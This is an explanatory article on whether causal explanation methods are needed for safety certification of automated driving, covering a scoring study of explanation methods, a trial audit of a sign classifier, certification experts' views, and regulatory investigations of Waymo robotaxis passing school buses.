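A counterfactual concerns how one past event would have turned out under different conditions. For example, if a car misread a stop sign on a wet evening, would it have read the sign correctly had the road been dry? Averages aren't enough to answer this, because whatever made that sign hard to read may be unusual. An accident investigator usually wants an answer about the individual event.

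In principle, people can use a structural causal model to answer questions at all three levels. The model is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, plus an equation for each variable. Here the arrows would run from cloud to rain, from cloud to darkness, and from darkness to misreading. The answers depend on the arrows being correct, whether people draw the diagram or a program infers it from data. One common program starts by connecting every pair of variables, then removes a connection when a statistical test finds no remaining dependence between the two after accounting for other variables.

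### Nineteen criteria and six methods

Priyadershi and colleagues turned the demands they had found into 19 criteria across seven stages of a system's life, then scored six classes of explanation method. Two of the classes, SHAP and Grad-CAM, attribute the output to parts of the input. Counterfactual explanations state what change to the input would have changed the output. The other three classes are the written reasons that some driving models produce, structural causal models, and causal tracing, which follows an effect back towards its source.

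The scoring considers only the kind of output a method produces, not how well the method works. The first criterion for hazard identification is that the explanation provides a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. A structural causal model meets this criterion because it consists of directed links. Counterfactual explanations partly meet it because each implies only one path. SHAP fails because it produces a ranked list of features, which contains no directed links, however accurate the ranking.

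A method gets two points for satisfying a criterion, one for partly satisfying it and none for failing. For each stage with $|C|$ criteria, the team subtracts the best score among the four other methods from the best score of the two causal ones, and divides by the maximum:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{best causal score} - \text{best other score}}{2|C|}$$

If the gap is at least 30%, the team concludes that the stage needs a causal method. Hazard identification has four criteria: the directed path, the size of the effect, control for misleading factors such as the darkness in the example, and a list of triggering conditions. Structural causal models satisfy all four and get 8 points out of 8. Counterfactual explanations, the best of the other methods, get 3, so the gap is (8 − 3)/8, or 62.5%.

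| Stage | Criteria | Gap in favour of causal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 62.5% |
| Safety requirements | 2 | none |
| Data management | 3 | 50% |
| Model development | 1 | none; written reasons do better |
| Verification | 2 | none |
| Runtime monitoring | 3 | none |
| Incident investigation | 4 | 50% |

Over all 19 criteria, the totals are:

| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
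|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal models | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanations | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasons | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

The team also compared these scores with two surveys of research on explaining automated driving, one covering 84 papers. SHAP, Grad-CAM and similar methods dominate in model development and verification. Structural causal models and causal tracing do not appear at any stage in either survey. If the scores are right, researchers have mostly developed explanations for the stages where many methods are adequate.

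### When the causal model met real data

An output of the right type can still be wrong, so Priyadershi and colleagues tested three of the methods in practice on an NVIDIA driving model that plans a path and writes out its reasons. They used 1,996 recorded driving clips and altered each with seven kinds of disturbance at several strengths, which gave 79,840 rows of results, including those for the undisturbed clips. They repeated the analysis with ten different splits of the clips into training and test sets.

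In the structural causal model's diagram, only brightness, darkness and random noise had a path to a change in the car's route at the strict statistical threshold the team chose. With a looser threshold, fog had one too. Motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor never did, although all three changed the planned route. The team says the statistical test missed these effects because they were smaller and most of their entries in the table were zero.

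A much simpler calculation found all seven. It took the average difference between the planned paths for clean and disturbed versions of the clips.

The method did worse at diagnosis, the task an incident investigator would most want it to do. The team trained a program to use signals further down the chain to identify which disturbance had caused a failure. It was right 30.4% of the time, while always guessing the most common disturbance would have been right 30.8% of the time.

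In one clip, the car approached a stop signal at low speed while the image was artificially bright, and its planned path changed by more than 32 metres on the team's measure. The causal model's learned diagnosis identified a symptom instead of the brightness, and SHAP ranked the brightness eighth. Across similar failures, in which the path changed but the written reason did not, SHAP put the active disturbance among its top five features 52.9% of the time, which is some help in deciding where to look. However, the SHAP values came from a fitted predictor that accounted for only about 12% of the variation in path changes, so a better predictor might have given a better ranking.

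### How strong is the case for causal methods?

It is hard to dispute the basic complaint that an assessor who needs a chain of events shouldn't accept a list of important pixels instead. The further conclusion that "three stages need causal methods" depends on several choices.

Priyadershi and colleagues read "cause" in Pearl's strict sense, in which evidence has to support claims about interventions or counterfactuals. An engineer writing a standard may simply have meant a well-reasoned account of what went wrong. The team acknowledges that other readings would favour causal methods less, and that five of its criteria spell out what the clauses imply rather than follow their wording directly. Two of those five are among the four criteria for hazard identification. If they were removed, the gap could be anywhere from 25% to 75% based on the published scores, and the low end would miss the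 team's own threshold.

The team checked that its three conclusions still hold if any single score is lowered by one step. This is reassuring about mistakes in individual scores, but it doesn't help much with the interpretation of "cause", because a looser interpretation would change several scores at once.

The four members of the team also scored the methods themselves. They plan to have two or three outside raters repeat the scoring blind, and they commit to downgrading any conclusion the raters dispute. All four work for NVIDIA, and the pilot used the company's data and driving model. They state that the criteria don't depend on any NVIDIA product, and it's hard to see how the company would gain from SHAP scoring badly. The more practical problem is that the same group chose the criteria and the methods and assigned the scores.

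Scoring by output type also gives credit too easily to methods that draw arrows. A program that drew them at random would satisfy the first criterion for hazard identification. In the pilot, the team credits the causal model with revealing insufficiencies in the dataset, a criterion for data management, because four disturbances were missing from its diagram. But those disturbances did affect the path, so the gaps were failures of the model's analysis. The team notes that a missing arrow may not indicate missing data, but keeps the full score.

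The comparison also leaves out the method that did best. Researchers who disturb a clip themselves and compare the result with the original are performing an intervention in Pearl's sense. Priyadershi and colleagues call this method a correlational screen, but it measured the effect of all seven disturbances without confounding factors such as cloud or darkness. It doesn't show the steps between the disturbance and the changed path. For many purposes, though, a safety engineer mostly needs to know that brightness changes the path, and by how much.

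For the same reason, their description of SHAP as purely associational is debatable. When SHAP hides the letters on a stop sign and runs the network again, it changes the input and records the effect. It then averages the effects of many such changes, and the effect of any single change is hard to recover from that average.

Engineers can make controlled changes much more easily with a sign classifier than with a driving model, because they can edit one picture and see the effect within seconds. The planner's response to a wrong classification is the difficult part of the chain, and it lies outside the classifier.

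#### Scoring a class encoding

Priyadershi and colleagues didn't score the NIST measurements, so any score for those measurements is an extrapolation. A fingerprint would probably do badly on hazard identification, because it doesn't show how a condition on the road leads to a misread sign or affects the error rate, and it doesn't list triggering conditions.

The measurement is far too slow for runtime monitoring. It is most promising for locating a fault after an incident, where a partial score seems fair. If a faulty classifier differed from several clean ones at a few units, engineers would know where to start looking, but they couldn't tell whether those differences caused the fault or resulted from it.

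Classifiers built from named concepts should do better. In the construction-zone assistant by Costa de Araujo and colleagues, an engineer can trace a missed roadworks sign to an undetected symbol, then set the symbol's value to 1 and check that the class changes. This tests one link in the causal chain, from the undetected symbol to the missed sign.

### What certification experts expect

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland from January to March 2024, before ISO/PAS 8800 was published. All knew something about both certification and explainable AI. They agreed that transparency matters for developing AI safely, which isn't surprising given their jobs. But they said most development processes still don't include explanation methods, partly because clients see too little benefit to pay for them.

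Those who used such methods often chose the easiest one to run. SHAP was common because it is free and simple, although the experts knew about the criticisms and doubted its reliability. They had no agreed way to judge whether one method was better than another.

Fresz and colleagues conclude that explanations can help developers find biases and faults but will probably have limited impact on certification. Certifiers need complete and correct information about a system. Current explanation methods guarantee neither, so certifiers who relied on them would sometimes approve a faulty system.

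The team found its 15 experts through its own contacts, and all were in three neighbouring countries, so they can't represent the whole profession. But the experts' view fits the evidence on attribution maps and trojan detectors.

### A trial audit of a sign classifier

*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) lists 50 requirements for AI in vehicles and tries out three of them in an audit of a ResNet-18 network trained on GTSRB. The team came from the car-parts maker ZF, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and a testing company.

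One requirement was to explain the model's decisions so that auditors could compare the trained model with the intended design. The team classed this as "highly recommended" at all four risk levels in ISO 26262. For the sign classifier, the team specified that a decision should depend on the sign's figure, colours "and/or" shape. The auditors made Grad-CAM maps for 60 images of each of the 43 classes. The maps highlighted the centre of the image, where the sign is, and the classifier passed.

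Another requirement concerned performance in the worst conditions, for which the team chose heavy rain as an example and set a minimum accuracy of 90%. The classifier failed, reaching 79% on 2,580 images with simulated rain. When the auditors deliberately changed pixels to cause errors, accuracy fell to 21%.

| Requirement | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions depend on figure, colour and/or shape | Grad-CAM maps highlight the centre | pass |
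| Separate training and test data | dataset records and code | pass |
| More than 90% accuracy in heavy rain | 79% | fail |

The audit was a demonstration, and Alagarswamy and colleagues stress that experts would have to justify the 90% limit and the simulated rain for a real car. But the explanation test was very easy to pass. GTSRB's pictures are cropped around the sign, so a map that always marked the middle would look right for every class. Because the specification uses "and/or", a network that used only colour would also pass. A poisoned network probably would too, because the poisoning shouldn't make it rely on anything outside the sign in ordinary images, and the trigger is itself a sticker on the sign.

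A stricter audit could start from the same maps and test whether the classifier relies on the regions they highlight. The auditors could replace the background, which shouldn't change the predicted class, and blank out the figure on a warning sign, which should. They could also recompute the maps with randomised weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did, to check that the centre isn't highlighted regardless of what the network has learned.

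### A regulator asks what went wrong

Regulators also ask for explanations after something has gone wrong, and they can attach penalties to the request. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, after its robotaxis drove past stopped school buses. On 3 December the agency sent Waymo a list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

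The agency asked Waymo for the causal and contributing factors in each incident. For the behaviour in general, it asked for Waymo's assessment of the causes, the "failure mechanism(s)" and the failure modes. It also requested a brief explanation of the decision-making behind each collision or possible traffic violation. If video alone didn't make the driving fully interpretable, Waymo had to add views of the perception, planning or other elements that had influenced the decision. Waymo faced penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it failed to answer.

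These questions concern particular events, so they are close to the counterfactual level. They also cover the whole driving system, including remote human assistants, software versions and maps as well as how Waymo detects and classifies stopped school buses. The agency's letter does not require a particular explanation method or an account of how a network encodes a bus.

A week later, Waymo gave a cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) for cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then moved off too early. The software had a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a bus as being in the way and drove it on to clear the path.

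ISO/PAS 8800 describes this kind of chain: a software change, a wrong prediction, a rule that gave the prediction too much weight, and a hazardous action. The report mentions no fault in recognising the bus or its lights. Waymo's engineers found the behaviour while analysing why such events had become more frequent, and they fixed it by stopping the feature from overriding the need to wait. The company installed the fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

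The incidents continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and determine what caused the later incidents.

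The query does not establish that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential. It also quotes Waymo as saying that it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and received no citations since March. Waymo's original explanation may have been correct for the incidents it covered. The same behaviour can have more than one cause, and removing one leaves the others in place.

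At least one later incident unfolded differently. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out.

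The board hasn't yet determined the probable cause. The assistant's mistake is an obvious candidate, but investigators would also want to know why the car needed assistance and why a single wrong answer was enough to send it past the bus. Waymo could replay the recorded scene in simulation with the answer changed to "Yes". If the simulated car remained stopped, the wrong answer was necessary for this violation; otherwise, investigators would have to look for another cause.
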